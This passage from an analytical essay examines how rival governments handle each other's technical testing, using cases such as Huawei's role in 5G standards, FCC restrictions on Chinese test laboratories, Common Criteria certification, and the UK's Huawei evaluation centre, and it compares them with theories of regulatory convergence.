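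Counts of contributions from the same period also put Huawei first, ahead of Ericsson and Nokia. But 3GPP gives every revision a new document number, so a company that rewrites one proposal five times can appear to have made several contributions. The proposal from Ericsson's group in Lisbon was number 10,604 in the working group's series for 2016, and it had eight companies' names on it. An analyst has to decide whether to credit all eight or only the first. A raw count also gives a spelling correction as much weight as a new channel code.

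Leadership posts matter because the chair runs the meeting and decides when to call a vote, although the rules require the chair to be impartial. 3GPP now limits how many of these posts companies from one country or region can hold. A working group has a chair and up to two vice chairs. Companies with headquarters in China can normally hold at most two of the three posts, and after four years with more than one, they are limited to one for the next four. Over eight years they can therefore hold at most half of the posts on average, unless nobody else stands. The same limit applies to American companies. On any single date, either side could be at its maximum or its minimum.

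Huawei was clearly a major author of 5G, but these figures don't show that it controlled the standard. 3GPP adopted its best-known proposal only for the control channel.

### What the sanctions did to meetings

Under American export law, telling a foreign company about controlled technology can count as an export, even if nothing crosses a border. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, an American engineer might have needed a licence to explain an unpublished design to a working group with Huawei engineers present. Published information was generally exempt, but standards meetings often discuss unpublished ideas.

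In June 2020 the Commerce Department let companies share some low-level technology with Huawei and its affiliates to develop a standard. According to CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities*, the exemption covered everyday technology and items controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, and it still left American companies at risk. It didn't cover software or the many other Chinese companies on the Entity List.

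That last gap caused trouble in the O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that writes specifications that let operators mix radio equipment from different suppliers. Several Chinese members faced American restrictions, including the chip designer Phytium, which the United States had added to its Entity List in April 2021. That August, Nokia suspended its technical work in the alliance for fear of American penalties, even though it is a Finnish company, so the legal risk had spread beyond American companies. The alliance changed its procedures in September, and Nokia returned.

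In September 2022, a new rule extended the exemption to any company on the Entity List and to software and some encryption technology (*Commerce Revises Export Rules on Entity List Companies Involved in Standard-Related Activities*, 2022; CSIS). The law firm Gesmer Updegrove welcomed the rule and noted that it also covered related work such as conformity assessment (*Dept. of Commerce Gives Industry What It Asked For Regarding Entity List*, 2022). But the exemption removes only the licence requirement that comes from the Entity List. Other export controls can still apply, according to the rule's text, published by the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (*Authorization of Certain Items to Entities on the Entity List*, 2022).

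There is little direct evidence of how often American engineers stayed silent, and companies that wanted a broader exemption had a reason to emphasise the problem. Still, the government changed its rules twice and said in 2022 that it did not want export controls to impede American leadership in standards. If American companies held back while Huawei kept talking, the sanction would have increased Huawei's influence over the standard.

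### A security test for network equipment

3GPP also writes *security assurance specifications*, which set out security tests for each type of network equipment. The GSMA, a trade association of mobile operators, uses them in its Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), which it launched in 2019.

Under the scheme, auditors chosen by the GSMA examine how the manufacturer develops software, fixes faults and controls changes. A laboratory then tests the product. It may scan for open connections, look for known vulnerabilities, and send malformed messages to see whether the equipment crashes. The laboratory needs accreditation under the international standard for testing laboratories, but it can belong to the manufacturer. Operators receive the reports and decide whether the equipment is good enough for them.

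Huawei announced in 2020 that its 5G base stations and core network equipment had passed. That year the UK, which had been examining Huawei's code for a decade, ordered the company's equipment removed from its 5G networks.

A NESAS pass shows that the manufacturer has a reasonable development process and that one version of a product passed a common set of tests. The tests aren't designed to find a backdoor hidden by a skilled engineer. They also can't show whether the Chinese government might order Huawei to send out a malicious update, which was a large part of Western governments' concern. Ericsson and Nokia took part in NESAS too, but their home governments didn't prompt the same concern.

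### 6G

ETSI's *3GPP Commits to Develop 6G Specifications* (2023) reports that all seven partners, including those from China and the United States, committed in December 2023 to developing 6G within 3GPP. The current release, Release 20, combines further work on 5G with studies for 6G. 3G4G (2026) reported that one of its new 5G-era specifications, on saving energy, reached its first Release 20 version in September 2026. The first 6G specifications are due in Release 21.

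3GPP's draft calendar for 2026 scheduled working group meetings in China in May and plenary meetings in Boston from 7 December. Locations matter because a company that misses three ordinary face-to-face meetings of a group in a row loses its vote in that group. A host country could therefore weaken a rival by refusing visas, without changing any technical rule, although 3GPP has a procedure to protect voting rights when exceptional circumstances restrict travel.

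### The United States drops Chinese test laboratories

Chinese laboratories are about to lose their role in testing devices for the American market, although Chinese engineers can still help write the 6G standard. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, requires a laboratory it recognises to test radio devices before they go on sale. The tests mostly concern radio emissions, including whether a device interferes with others.

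Until 2015 the FCC accepted tests only from the United States and from countries that had a mutual recognition agreement with it, according to FCC (2026). It then began to recognise accredited laboratories elsewhere, and most testing ended up in China. It has been reversing that policy since 2025:

| Date | FCC action |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Bars laboratories that a foreign adversary owns or controls |
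| September 2025 | Starts proceedings against seven laboratories owned or controlled by the Chinese government, after recognition of four others had expired |
| April 2026 | Offers faster review of some devices tested in the United States or in countries with a reciprocal agreement; has by now withdrawn or refused recognition of 23 laboratories |
| October 2026 | Votes to end recognition of all laboratories in countries without such an agreement, including China, from 1 December 2028 |

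The first two rows come from FCC (2025) and its September announcement. *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the October vote was unanimous.

The 2025 rule covered laboratories according to who controlled them, while the new one goes by location and so also covers private laboratories in China and the Chinese branches of Western testing companies. Chinese laboratories tested 82% of devices in 2025 and American ones about 4%, according to The Express Tribune's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026).

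One of the FCC's reasons is that laboratories see confidential products months before they go on sale, and could steal designs or let insecure equipment through. Another is that it can compel a laboratory in the United States to answer questions, while some foreign companies have used the rules on serving legal papers abroad to avoid accountability, according to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026). The agency also wants other countries to accept American test results in return.

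None of these reasons depends on Chinese results being wrong. The FCC can already act against individual laboratories that falsify data, and in June 2026 it began proceedings against one that had apparently done so repeatedly. Some of the companies that asked for tighter rules run test laboratories and would gain business from the change.

The demand for reciprocity is hard to take entirely at face value. According to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026), China's commerce ministry says it repeatedly proposed talks on a mutual recognition agreement and the United States responded negatively. This is only China's account, but the FCC is unlikely to want an agreement while it considers Chinese laboratories a security risk. An agreement would normally commit the FCC to treating Chinese test reports no less favourably than American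 ones, and it would leave those laboratories with early access to the same products.

The agency had also considered milder ways to discourage Chinese testing. In April the FCC asked for comments on a $20,000 fee for each device tested in a country without an agreement. The other fees in the schedule ran from $35 to $140. It also suggested longer waiting periods or more checks on products already on sale. Extra checks would deal with false results, but they wouldn't stop a laboratory from copying a design.

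Manufacturers now have two years to move their testing. Laboratories in the United States and in countries with an agreement tested 16% of devices in 2024, so they would need to test about six times as many to cover them all. China has promised "further necessary measures" if the FCC goes ahead.

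## Testing a rival's product at home: Common Criteria and the UK's Huawei centre

A government that doesn't trust foreign laboratories can insist on testing a product at home. The usual method for testing the security of IT products is Common Criteria, under which a licensed laboratory evaluates the product and a national body certifies it. The United Kingdom went much further with Huawei. From 2010, engineers with high-level security clearance examined the company's source code in Oxfordshire, and ten years later they were still finding flaws.

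### How a product gets a certificate

Common Criteria merged several American, Canadian and European schemes in the 1990s and is now an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408. Certification normally works like this:

1. The manufacturer writes a *security target*. This document defines which parts of the product the laboratory will evaluate, which threats they should resist, and what the manufacturer assumes about how customers will use them.
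2. The security target may follow a *protection profile*, a reusable set of requirements for one kind of product, such as firewalls.
3. The manufacturer chooses an assurance level from 1 to 7, unless the profile already fixes what the laboratory must do.
4. A licensed laboratory, which the manufacturer pays, studies the evidence, runs tests and looks for weaknesses.
5. The national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

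| Assurance level | What the evaluator examines | Attacker the product should resist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the security features work as documented | Basic |
| 2–3 | Also the outline of the design and the manufacturer's own tests | Basic |
| 4 | Also the detailed design and some of the source code | Slightly stronger |
| 5 | Also a more rigorous description of the design | Moderate |
| 6–7 | Still stricter evidence, including mathematical models | Highly skilled |

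A product's Common Criteria level measures how thoroughly the evaluator examined it. A level 4 product may be less secure than a level 2 product whose manufacturer made more ambitious security claims.

### Why governments recognise less than they used to

In 1998, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to recognise one another's certificates up to level 4. The arrangement now has about 30 members, and some of them are rivals. Pakistan, for example, has agreed to recognise certificates from every member that issues them, including India. Members can make an exception for products that protect classified information, so Pakistan doesn't have to accept Indian certificates for those products.

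The members cut back recognition in 2014. They now recognise a certificate only if the evaluation followed a *collaborative protection profile*, agreed by experts from several countries, or if it covers only levels 1 and 2. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could write its own security target and then choose the laboratory and the country. Evaluations at levels 3 and 4 relied heavily on the evaluator's judgement, so two level 4 certificates for similar products could be hard to compare. A collaborative profile sets out the tests in detail, so laboratories in different countries should reach the same result.

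Most of these governments were on good terms, so distrust between states can't explain the change. A smaller group of European countries kept recognising each other's certificates at higher levels.

### China's version

China adopted the standard in 2001 as GB/T 18336, and its own bodies issue certificates at numbered levels. China doesn't belong to the recognition arrangement, so although it uses the same method as the members, neither side accepts the other's certificates. A foreign manufacturer that needs a Chinese certificate has to go through a Chinese evaluation.

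New members need the consent of all existing ones, so the United States alone could block China. Other governments would also be reluctant to rely on CNITSEC, one of the main Chinese evaluators, because it is widely thought to belong to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. China could make a similar complaint about Britain's IT security authority, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

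Chinese companies can still get certificates abroad, because the scheme doesn't exclude manufacturers by nationality. Huawei has obtained them from European certifiers for products that include base station software.

### What a certificate leaves untested

A certificate covers one version of a product, in one configuration, under the assumptions in the security target. These assumptions can be generous. Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002 under a profile that assumed well-managed users without hostile intent, which was hardly true of computers connected to the internet.

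At levels 1 to 3, the evaluator doesn't need to see the source code. Even at level 4, the evaluator checks the manufacturer's claims and searches for exploitable weaknesses within a limited budget. Like a NESAS pass, a certificate can't rule out a well-hidden backdoor or a malicious update.

### The centre in Banbury

Huawei had been supplying British fixed-line networks since 2005. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but the NCSC directed its work. The staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services must hold.

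Since 2014 an Oversight Board has supervised the centre and reported to the government every year. The head of the NCSC chairs it, and a senior Huawei executive is the deputy chair. Under the terms of reference in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), the Board works by consensus, but GCHQ makes the final decision in a dispute. The Board agreed its next three reports unanimously, so Huawei's own representatives accepted the criticism in them, which makes the findings hard to dismiss as propaganda.

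The NCSC, the centre and the network operators together chose which products to evaluate each year, and the NCSC wanted every relevant product evaluated at least once every two years. Evaluators examined a product alone or as part of an operator's actual network. They scanned the code with their own tools, looked for weaknesses and judged how much damage an attacker could do with each.

They then reported the results to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. Huawei needed the details to fix the flaws, but anyone who had them could use them to attack a network that hadn't installed the fix. In 2019 the centre found a vulnerability of national significance and delayed giving Huawei the full details so that British operators could protect themselves first, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020).

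The accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and found no major problems. They complained most often that Huawei delivered equipment late. In 2020, Huawei missed the agreed date for six of nine hardware requests, though the Board said this hadn't affected the work.

### Is the code they read the code in use?

Engineers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into a *binary*, the file that actually runs on the equipment. A manufacturer could show clean source code to an evaluator and install a binary made from something else. To rule this out, the centre tried to establish *binary equivalence*:

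1. Huawei supplies the complete source code and the tools it used to build the product.
2. The centre builds its own binary from them.
3. It compares this binary with the version that Huawei sells.
4. It looks for an innocent explanation for every difference. The two files needn't be identical.
5. It checks that the operator has installed the same version.

Success would show only that the centre had read the right code. The code could still be insecure.

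The first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei didn't commit to providing all of it until December 2016, and finished resending the code during 2017. The new packages all contained more code than the old ones, so the centre had been examining incomplete code for about seven years while Huawei was supposedly giving it full access.

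Huawei's build process was so disorderly that, even with the full code, it couldn't reliably produce the same binary twice. Some build computers still held files from earlier builds, and some tools could give different outputs from the same input. By early 2018 the centre could reproduce one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but operators couldn't install that version because it didn't work with the rest of their networks. The centre verified eight builds in 2019, but these still came from a special project for the UK, whereas the NCSC wanted equivalence to be a routine result of the way Huawei made software.

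### What the Oversight Board found

| Year of work | Product evaluations | Binary equivalence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 1 product | Only limited assurance, because of shortcomings in Huawei's engineering |
| 2018 | 39 | Checks on further products unfinished | No material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 builds | Limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | 8 builds | Specific faults fixed, but no overall improvement in quality |

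The report on 2017 also warned that Huawei was using another company's operating system that would lose normal support in 2020, although many products containing it would stay in service longer.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) gives the most detail. The centre compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, because the later one was supposed to include the company's improvements. It counted copies of OpenSSL, a free library that many products use to encrypt communications. Whenever someone discovers a flaw in a library, the manufacturer has to find and fix every copy in its product.

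| OpenSSL in the 4G base station | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, from 4 releases | 6, from 2 releases |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 releases | 17, from 3 releases |
| Fragments | From 10 releases | From 10 releases |

This was a real improvement, but the later version still seemed to contain code with 10 publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating to 2006.

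The centre also checked whether programmers had followed Huawei's own rules on handling memory. Some old functions copy data without checking that it fits in the space available, which can let an attacker overwrite other parts of memory. Of more than 5,600 direct calls to one family of copying functions, about 11% used unsafe versions. Some programmers had defined a function with "SAFE" in its name that simply called the unsafe one. The Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

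Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on changing how it wrote software. The NCSC welcomed the money but said it had seen no credible plan.

The following year the centre had to examine five versions of Huawei's 5G base station because the UK's four mobile operators weren't all using the same one. It also found critical vulnerabilities in fixed broadband equipment. Huawei later patched them, but the patch introduced a command that turned off some of the product's other defences. The centre reported significantly more vulnerabilities than the several hundred it had found in 2018. The NCSC put this down to better work by the evaluators and some very badly written components, and didn't think Huawei's products were getting worse.

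The last published report, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), is the most favourable to Huawei. During 2020 the company fixed every vulnerability the centre reported. Huawei and the operators had also dealt with all but 25% of the circuit boards running the old operating system. But the evaluators kept finding new examples of the same underlying problems.

### Bad engineering or sabotage?

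According to the reports on 2018 and 2019, the NCSC blamed the defects on basic engineering and security failings and did not believe they resulted from Chinese state interference. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, went further and said the report published in 2019 confirmed that the company's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019).

The report doesn't support that. The NCSC was explaining the flaws it knew about, and a team of about 40 people couldn't have found every flaw in so much code. A deliberate weakness can also look exactly like a careless one, and one more unsafe memory call would hardly have stood out among several hundred. China might not have needed a backdoor anyway, since any attacker who knew about the ordinary vulnerabilities and could reach the equipment could have exploited them.

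The internet activist John Gilmore raised a fair objection on Huawei's side, writing on a cryptography mailing list that the centre was finding security problems typical of the whole industry (Gilmore, 2020, *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*). The NCSC said Huawei fell short of good industry practice, but the UK has published no similar examination of Ericsson or Nokia. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Huawei's code was worse than its competitors', or by how much.

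### The American chip rule

In January 2020 the British government decided it could manage the risk. It barred "high-risk" suppliers from the core of 5G networks and limited them to 35% of the access network, which connects phones to the core. Six months later it banned Huawei from 5G completely.

The centre had not discovered anything new to prompt this. On 15 May 2020 the United States had extended its sanctions to chips that other companies made for Huawei, anywhere in the world, if the chips were Huawei's own designs and the production involved controlled American technology. The earlier Entity List sanctions had been easier to live with, because Huawei had stockpiled parts and replaced American chips with its own. The new rule cut off the supply of those replacements. The NCSC's published analysis considered four possibilities:

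| Possible outcome | The NCSC's view |
|---|---|
| Huawei breaks the American rule | Huawei ruled this out, and it could bring sanctions that stopped Huawei from supporting existing equipment |
| Huawei redesigns its products around other companies' chips | Risky, given Huawei's engineering record, and easy for the United States to block |
| Huawei and its partners make chips without American technology | Normally a matter of decades, using tools that nobody had tested |
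| The United States relaxes the rule | Unlikely |

In the second and third cases, the centre would have had to start again on unfamiliar hardware. It was already struggling to recruit, and the NCSC thought it might never gain confidence in the new products. The rule could also have stopped Huawei from sending equipment and designs to the centre, because the centre belonged to Huawei UK, which was on the Entity List. Huawei and the NCSC solved that problem in November by moving the centre into a separate company.

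By then the UK government had announced, in *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020), published on 14 July, that operators could buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and had to remove any they already had by the end of 2027. Fibre broadband got a longer transition because Nokia was the only other large supplier and the NCSC considered dependence on one company a greater danger.

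### Was the chip rule a pretext?

The United States had been pressing its allies to exclude Huawei, and many Conservative MPs had opposed the January decision, so ministers had political reasons to change course. The chip rule also explains the purchase ban better than the removal. Existing equipment contained the old chips, and the NCSC was willing to keep supervising it. The NCSC did worry that later sanctions might prevent Huawei from maintaining that equipment. This was a technical reason to remove it eventually, but a weaker one than the reason to stop buying more.

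On the other hand, the government had said in January that further sanctions could change the assessment. The NCSC also advised against removing all Huawei equipment quickly, because replacing so much of the country's networks at once would be more dangerous than keeping the equipment. A government that believed the equipment was already sabotaged would be unlikely to leave it in place for seven years. The sanctions were probably a real reason for the ban, and they also gave ministers a convenient way to make a decision many people already wanted.

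Huawei's UK spokesman, Ed Brewster, called the ban bad news for anyone with a mobile phone and said it would widen the digital divide (Telecoms Tech News, 2020). China's ambassador in London, Liu Xiaoming, called it disappointing and wrong, and questioned whether Britain still offered foreign companies a fair and non-discriminatory market. Even some supporters of the ban accepted that it would be expensive. Johnston (2020) reported that it would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by up to three years.

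### Removing the equipment

The ban became legally binding in October 2022, when the government sent directions to 35 operators (UK government, *Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). The operators had to remove Huawei equipment from the core of their networks by 31 December 2023. The UK government's *Final Huawei Designated Vendor Direction* also required that Huawei equipment serve no more than 35% of the premises on a full-fibre network by 31 October 2023.

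The core deadline was originally January 2023, according to ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024). BT missed even the later date. Mobile World Live reported that BT had finished 99% of the work, and that the remaining equipment handled 2G and 3G services, which made up less than 1% of its traffic. The deadline for removing Huawei from 5G is the end of 2027.

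Telecoms operators now have to do more of the checking themselves. The UK government's *Ofcom security report for the period October 2024 to October 2025* says that their security has continued to improve, but that some seem to be struggling to test equipment before they sign a contract for it.

### What the access was worth

Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* argued that finding so many problems showed the arrangement was working. The NCSC said the same. British operators learned about hundreds of vulnerabilities that a certificate might never have revealed, and Huawei had to fix them. The NCSC also knew the equipment well enough to tell Huawei how to repair it, and did so once in 2019. This knowledge is part of the reason Britain could remove the equipment slowly.

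But the centre could examine only what Huawei had already built, and every large update meant more code to read. In principle, more staff and a cleaner build process would have helped with the updates. Testing could not have revealed Huawei's future intentions, or protected Britain from depending on a supplier that another government could cut off, as the United States, Britain's closest ally, later did.

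The centre kept working after the ban because Huawei equipment was still in use. In 2021 Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, decided to stop publishing the annual report, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, so the public can't tell whether Huawei's software has improved since then.

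## Which conditions went with convergence

The United States approves some drugs on the strength of Chinese trials, yet it has decided to stop accepting radio tests from Chinese laboratories, although a radio test is much easier to repeat than a drug trial. Whether rivals share a test clearly depends on more than how difficult the test is. Seven conditions might explain the differences:

1. Gain: the side that must change its rules, or give up doing its own test, gets a market or a supply in return.
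2. Repeatable: the result doesn't depend on who runs the test.
3. Checkable: the side with doubts can check for itself.
4. Regulators: each side has a competent regulator with legal power.
5. Separable: governments can keep the tested thing apart from military secrets.
6. Accident: both sides have suffered, or fear, the same accident.
7. Refusal: each side keeps the right to say no.

A European Commission document on trade in regulated goods lists its own conditions, mostly compatible rules, impartial certification, and adequate technical and administrative infrastructure. Rivals share those concerns, but they also worry about secrets and each other's motives.

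| Case | Level reached | Gain | Repeatable | Checkable | Regulators | Separable | Accident | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug guidelines (ICH) | Common method | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Foreign drug trials | Accepted data | Varies by drug | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drug factory inspections, US and China | None | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
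| Approving a rival's Covid vaccine | None | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Admitting travellers with Chinese vaccines | Accepted verdict (WHO's) | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear safety reviews | Common method | Partly | No | By invitation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign aircraft landing | Accepted verdict | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited |
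| Foreign aircraft designs | Reliance | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mobile network specifications (3GPP) | Common method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Partly | No | Yes |
| Radio tests in Chinese laboratories | Accepted data, until 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| IT security certificates, China and the West | Common method | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
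| Huawei equipment in Britain | None; Britain tested for itself | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

### What the accepting side gains

Wherever a government accepted foreign data or a foreign verdict, it got something it wanted, such as new drugs, visitors or flights. When Europe's medicines agency reviewed CoronaVac and China's regulator considered the BioNTech vaccine, Europe and China already had other vaccines, and neither regulator approved the foreign one.

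Sintilimab and toripalimab make a closer comparison. Both relied on trials run entirely in Asia, but the FDA approved only toripalimab, for which American patients had few alternatives. Sintilimab's trial also compared it with chemotherapy alone, which was outdated only because Americans already had a better treatment, so this flaw too came partly from the availability of alternatives.

A gain therefore looks almost necessary for accepting data, but it is also the easiest condition to find in hindsight, because somebody profits from almost any trade. It isn't sufficient, since the FCC voted to end recognition of Chinese radio laboratories even though device makers benefit from them.

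### Repeating the test or checking the records

Huawei's engineers helped write the 5G standards while governments were removing Huawei's equipment. This happened partly because any competitor could test Huawei's proposals and get the same result, whereas the British evaluators' findings about its equipment depended heavily on who examined it.

The two settings also differed in other ways. A standard without Huawei might have split the world market, whereas British operators could buy from Ericsson or Nokia. The contrast supports the idea that repeatability mattered, but we can't tell from it how much repeatability mattered on its own.

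Drug trials show that regulators can accept a test result without the test being repeatable. Nobody reruns a trial of several hundred cancer patients to check a hospital's results. Regulators accept them because they can inspect the records, and they delay their decision when they can't inspect, as the FDA did with tislelizumab. That case is better evidence than most of the comparisons between different products, because the drug and the regulator were the same before and after the inspection.

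A third party can sometimes do the checking, as WHO did for the Chinese vaccines that the United States accepted at its border. A government therefore seems to need a repeatable result, access to the evidence, or a trusted third party before it accepts another government's data or verdict. Governments can share a test method without any of these, since each does its own testing.

Even good access doesn't guarantee acceptance. Britain had more access to Huawei's products than any other government in these cases had to a rival's, and used it to document why it had only limited confidence in them. The radio laboratories are an even clearer exception. Their tests are still repeatable, but the FCC is dropping the laboratories, partly because repeating a test doesn't stop a laboratory from copying confidential designs.

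### Competent regulators

Bach and Newman (2008), in *Governing Lipitor and Listerine*, make the regulator the centre of their theory. They define *regulatory capacity* as the ability to set market rules, monitor companies and punish violations, which takes expert staff, coherent authority and legal sanctions. Their prediction depends on how two large markets compare:

- If both have high capacity, their regulators cooperate.
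- If only one does, it imposes its own rules on foreign producers.
- If neither does, companies sort the matter out through the market.

China's drug regulator fits this fairly well, since it joined ICH only after hiring more reviewers and clearing most of its backlog. Meanwhile, the FDA was sending its own inspectors to Chinese factories, as the theory predicts for unequal regulators. It still does, though China's regulator is now much stronger.

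Mobile standards are an exception, because companies write them and no regulator has to approve the result. Having capable regulators on both sides isn't enough either. The United States and the EU concluded a mutual recognition agreement in 1997, but Bach and Newman report that the FDA's resistance largely stalled it. The FDA did not begin using European inspections in place of its own until 2017. Two friendly and well-staffed regulators needed twenty years, so the lack of such an agreement with China can be explained without rivalry.

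Pelkmans notes in *Mutual Recognition* that recognition agreements have disappointed in world trade, even though most cover only the testing and certification of exports. The EU made recognition work among its own members with a very demanding system, which he suspects is too intrusive for many other countries.

Regulators also repeat work when they have no obvious need to. Dangy-Caye and colleagues studied new drug applications in ten growing markets, including China, in 2021 and 2022. Companies included a certificate from another country's regulator, meant to support reliance, with 63% of the applications. Yet 59% of all applications received a full review. In Egypt, 88% of the fully reviewed applications included the certificate. Dangy-Caye and colleagues suggest caution or old habits as the reason. Shared guidelines and competent colleagues abroad evidently don't lead to reliance by themselves.

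### Military secrets

Nuclear safety reviews exclude weapons plants and submarine reactors, and they continued after the United States put one of China's main reactor operators on the Entity List. Huawei's equipment had no similar boundary between civilian and state use, because the same network carries private calls and government business. Britain feared that a foreign state could gain access to that network.

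The separation doesn't have to be complete. Pakistan recognises Indian IT security certificates but can make an exception for classified uses, and the FDA approved tislelizumab although one researcher on the drug's trial works at a Chinese military hospital. Convergence seems to need some way of setting the military part aside, but Huawei is the only case here that clearly lacked one, and its exclusion had several other causes.

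### A shared accident

Chernobyl gave both Cold War blocs a reason to review each other's plants, but accidents don't explain how much governments share. In nuclear safety, where the fear is greatest, governments share only a common method and advice. Drug regulators accept foreign data, though they had no comparable shared disaster. Covid threatened every country at once, yet China, the EU and the United States still didn't rely on WHO's judgment to approve one another's vaccines.

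An accident can also reduce trust. The 737 MAX crashes made China and Europe less willing to rely on the FAA, and contaminated heparin led the FDA to send more inspectors abroad. A shared fear helps set up an institution but seems to have little effect on how far regulatory systems converge.

### The right to refuse

Every government in these cases kept some right to refuse, so this condition can't explain why some shared more than others. It may still be necessary, since no rival agreed to accept whatever the other side approved. The Chicago Convention comes closest to requiring that, but under it governments don't have to accept aircraft that fall below minimum standards.

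Whether a government accepts another's verdict seems to depend more on how much it risks by accepting than on its formal right to refuse. The two accepted verdicts concerned aircraft registered by another country and travellers vaccinated by another country, so the accepting government avoided responsibility for the product itself. If a French airline buys a C919, or a British hospital wants to inject CoronaVac, the government takes on that responsibility and wants its own review. American and Chinese aviation authorities likewise accept each other's approval of minor design changes but closely examine a new aircraft. The size of the risk predicts acceptance in these cases better than any of the seven conditions, although there are only three examples.

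### Drezner: agreement among large markets

Most theories of convergence are meant to explain why countries adopt the same rules, so they help explain common methods more than whether one country will believe another's results.

Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* that the size of a country's internal market determines its influence. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), he calls agreement among the great powers a "necessary and sufficient condition" for effective global governance. He counted only the United States and the EU as great powers at the time. Whether they agree depends on how much it would cost their domestic industries to adjust. If adjusting would cost too much, each promotes its own standard, as they did for genetically modified crops. They may also settle for what Drezner calls "sham standards", which Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007) describes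 as too loose to have any real effect.

This theory fits mobile networks well. A single standard had support in all the large markets, and the US government twice relaxed its sanctions so that American companies could keep working on it with Huawei. Nuclear safety is harder to explain. The standards aren't binding, but China acted on most of the advice, so they were hardly a sham.

China's entry into ICH also fits the theory poorly. A review of the book in *Ethics & International Affairs* (21.4, Winter 2007) warned that the rise of China and India would make agreement less likely. But China had a very large market by 2017 and still adopted the Western and Japanese rules. The review also noted that Drezner's evidence came from a small sample. Ann Florini, replying to him in Cato Unbound (2007), thought he had badly overstated a useful point.

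Bach and Newman test the role of market size directly. The EU caught up with the United States in influence over drug rules even as its share of world drug sales fell from 37.8% in 1990 to 27.8% in 2003 and the American share rose from 31.1% to 49.1%. In cosmetics, the EU led from the start, because it had binding rules while the American industry largely regulated itself. China also followed the EU on cosmetics, and in 2007 it banned many of the ingredients on the EU's list. A country with a large market has the means to impose rules, but it still needs a regulator that can write and enforce them.

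### Simmons: incentives and spillovers

In *The International Politics of Harmonization*, Simmons (2001) starts with a dominant country that changes its financial rules for its own reasons. What happens next depends on whether other countries benefit from copying the change and whether the dominant country suffers if they don't.

| | Others profit by copying | Others profit by diverging |
|---|---|---|
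| Divergence hurts the dominant country a lot | Markets spread the rule, and an institution offers information and help (bank capital) | The dominant country applies political pressure, often through an institution that monitors and punishes (money laundering) |
| Divergence hurts it little | Markets spread the rule, and institutions do little (accounting standards) | Little harmonization (evidence of securities fraud) |

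ICH belongs in the left-hand column because Chinese exporters profited from American and European rules, so nobody had to force China to adopt them. Nuclear safety belongs at the top left, since an accident would hurt everyone and China wanted foreign reactors and expertise. Here the framework predicts an institution that informs and helps states without compelling them, and the IAEA's safety work largely fits that description.

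Simmons admits that her fourth example fits badly, because securities regulators signed many bilateral agreements to share information where she expected little cooperation. She also says that spillovers are hard to measure in advance. Without a measurement, researchers may be tempted to place a case in the table after seeing how it ended. Her assumption of a single dominant country suits finance in the 1990s better than mobile networks, where American, European and Chinese companies all had influence.

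### Haas: communities of experts

Haas (1992) gives experts a larger role in his *Introduction* to a special issue on international policy coordination. He describes *epistemic communities*, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of proof and a practical policy aim. Governments turn to them when a problem is complex and uncertain, often after a shock. If the experts agree and gain positions in government, cooperation can outlast a change in the balance of power.

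Nuclear reviewers best match Haas's description of an epistemic community. They share standards, the accidents gave them influence, and an American joined the 2025 mission to China despite years of worsening relations. Mobile engineers are a worse match because they work for companies with patents at stake. Haas says that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from a policy debate if the evidence undermined their beliefs, while an interest group would carry on. A company is unlikely to abandon its own channel code so readily.

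*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) defends the idea of epistemic communities but also collects the main objections to it. David Toke and Ronald Krebs doubt that experts have such easy access to decision-makers. Krebs adds that experts may be serving their own careers or their country's interests. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argue that experts end up bargaining like everyone else. The division of 5G between two kinds of code could be such a bargain.

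The Huawei centre shows how little expert agreement can settle. British officials and Huawei's own representatives agreed on the findings, but American sanctions and British politics influenced the ban more than the findings did. This is consistent with Haas's view that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve.

### Büthe and Mattli: private standard-setting

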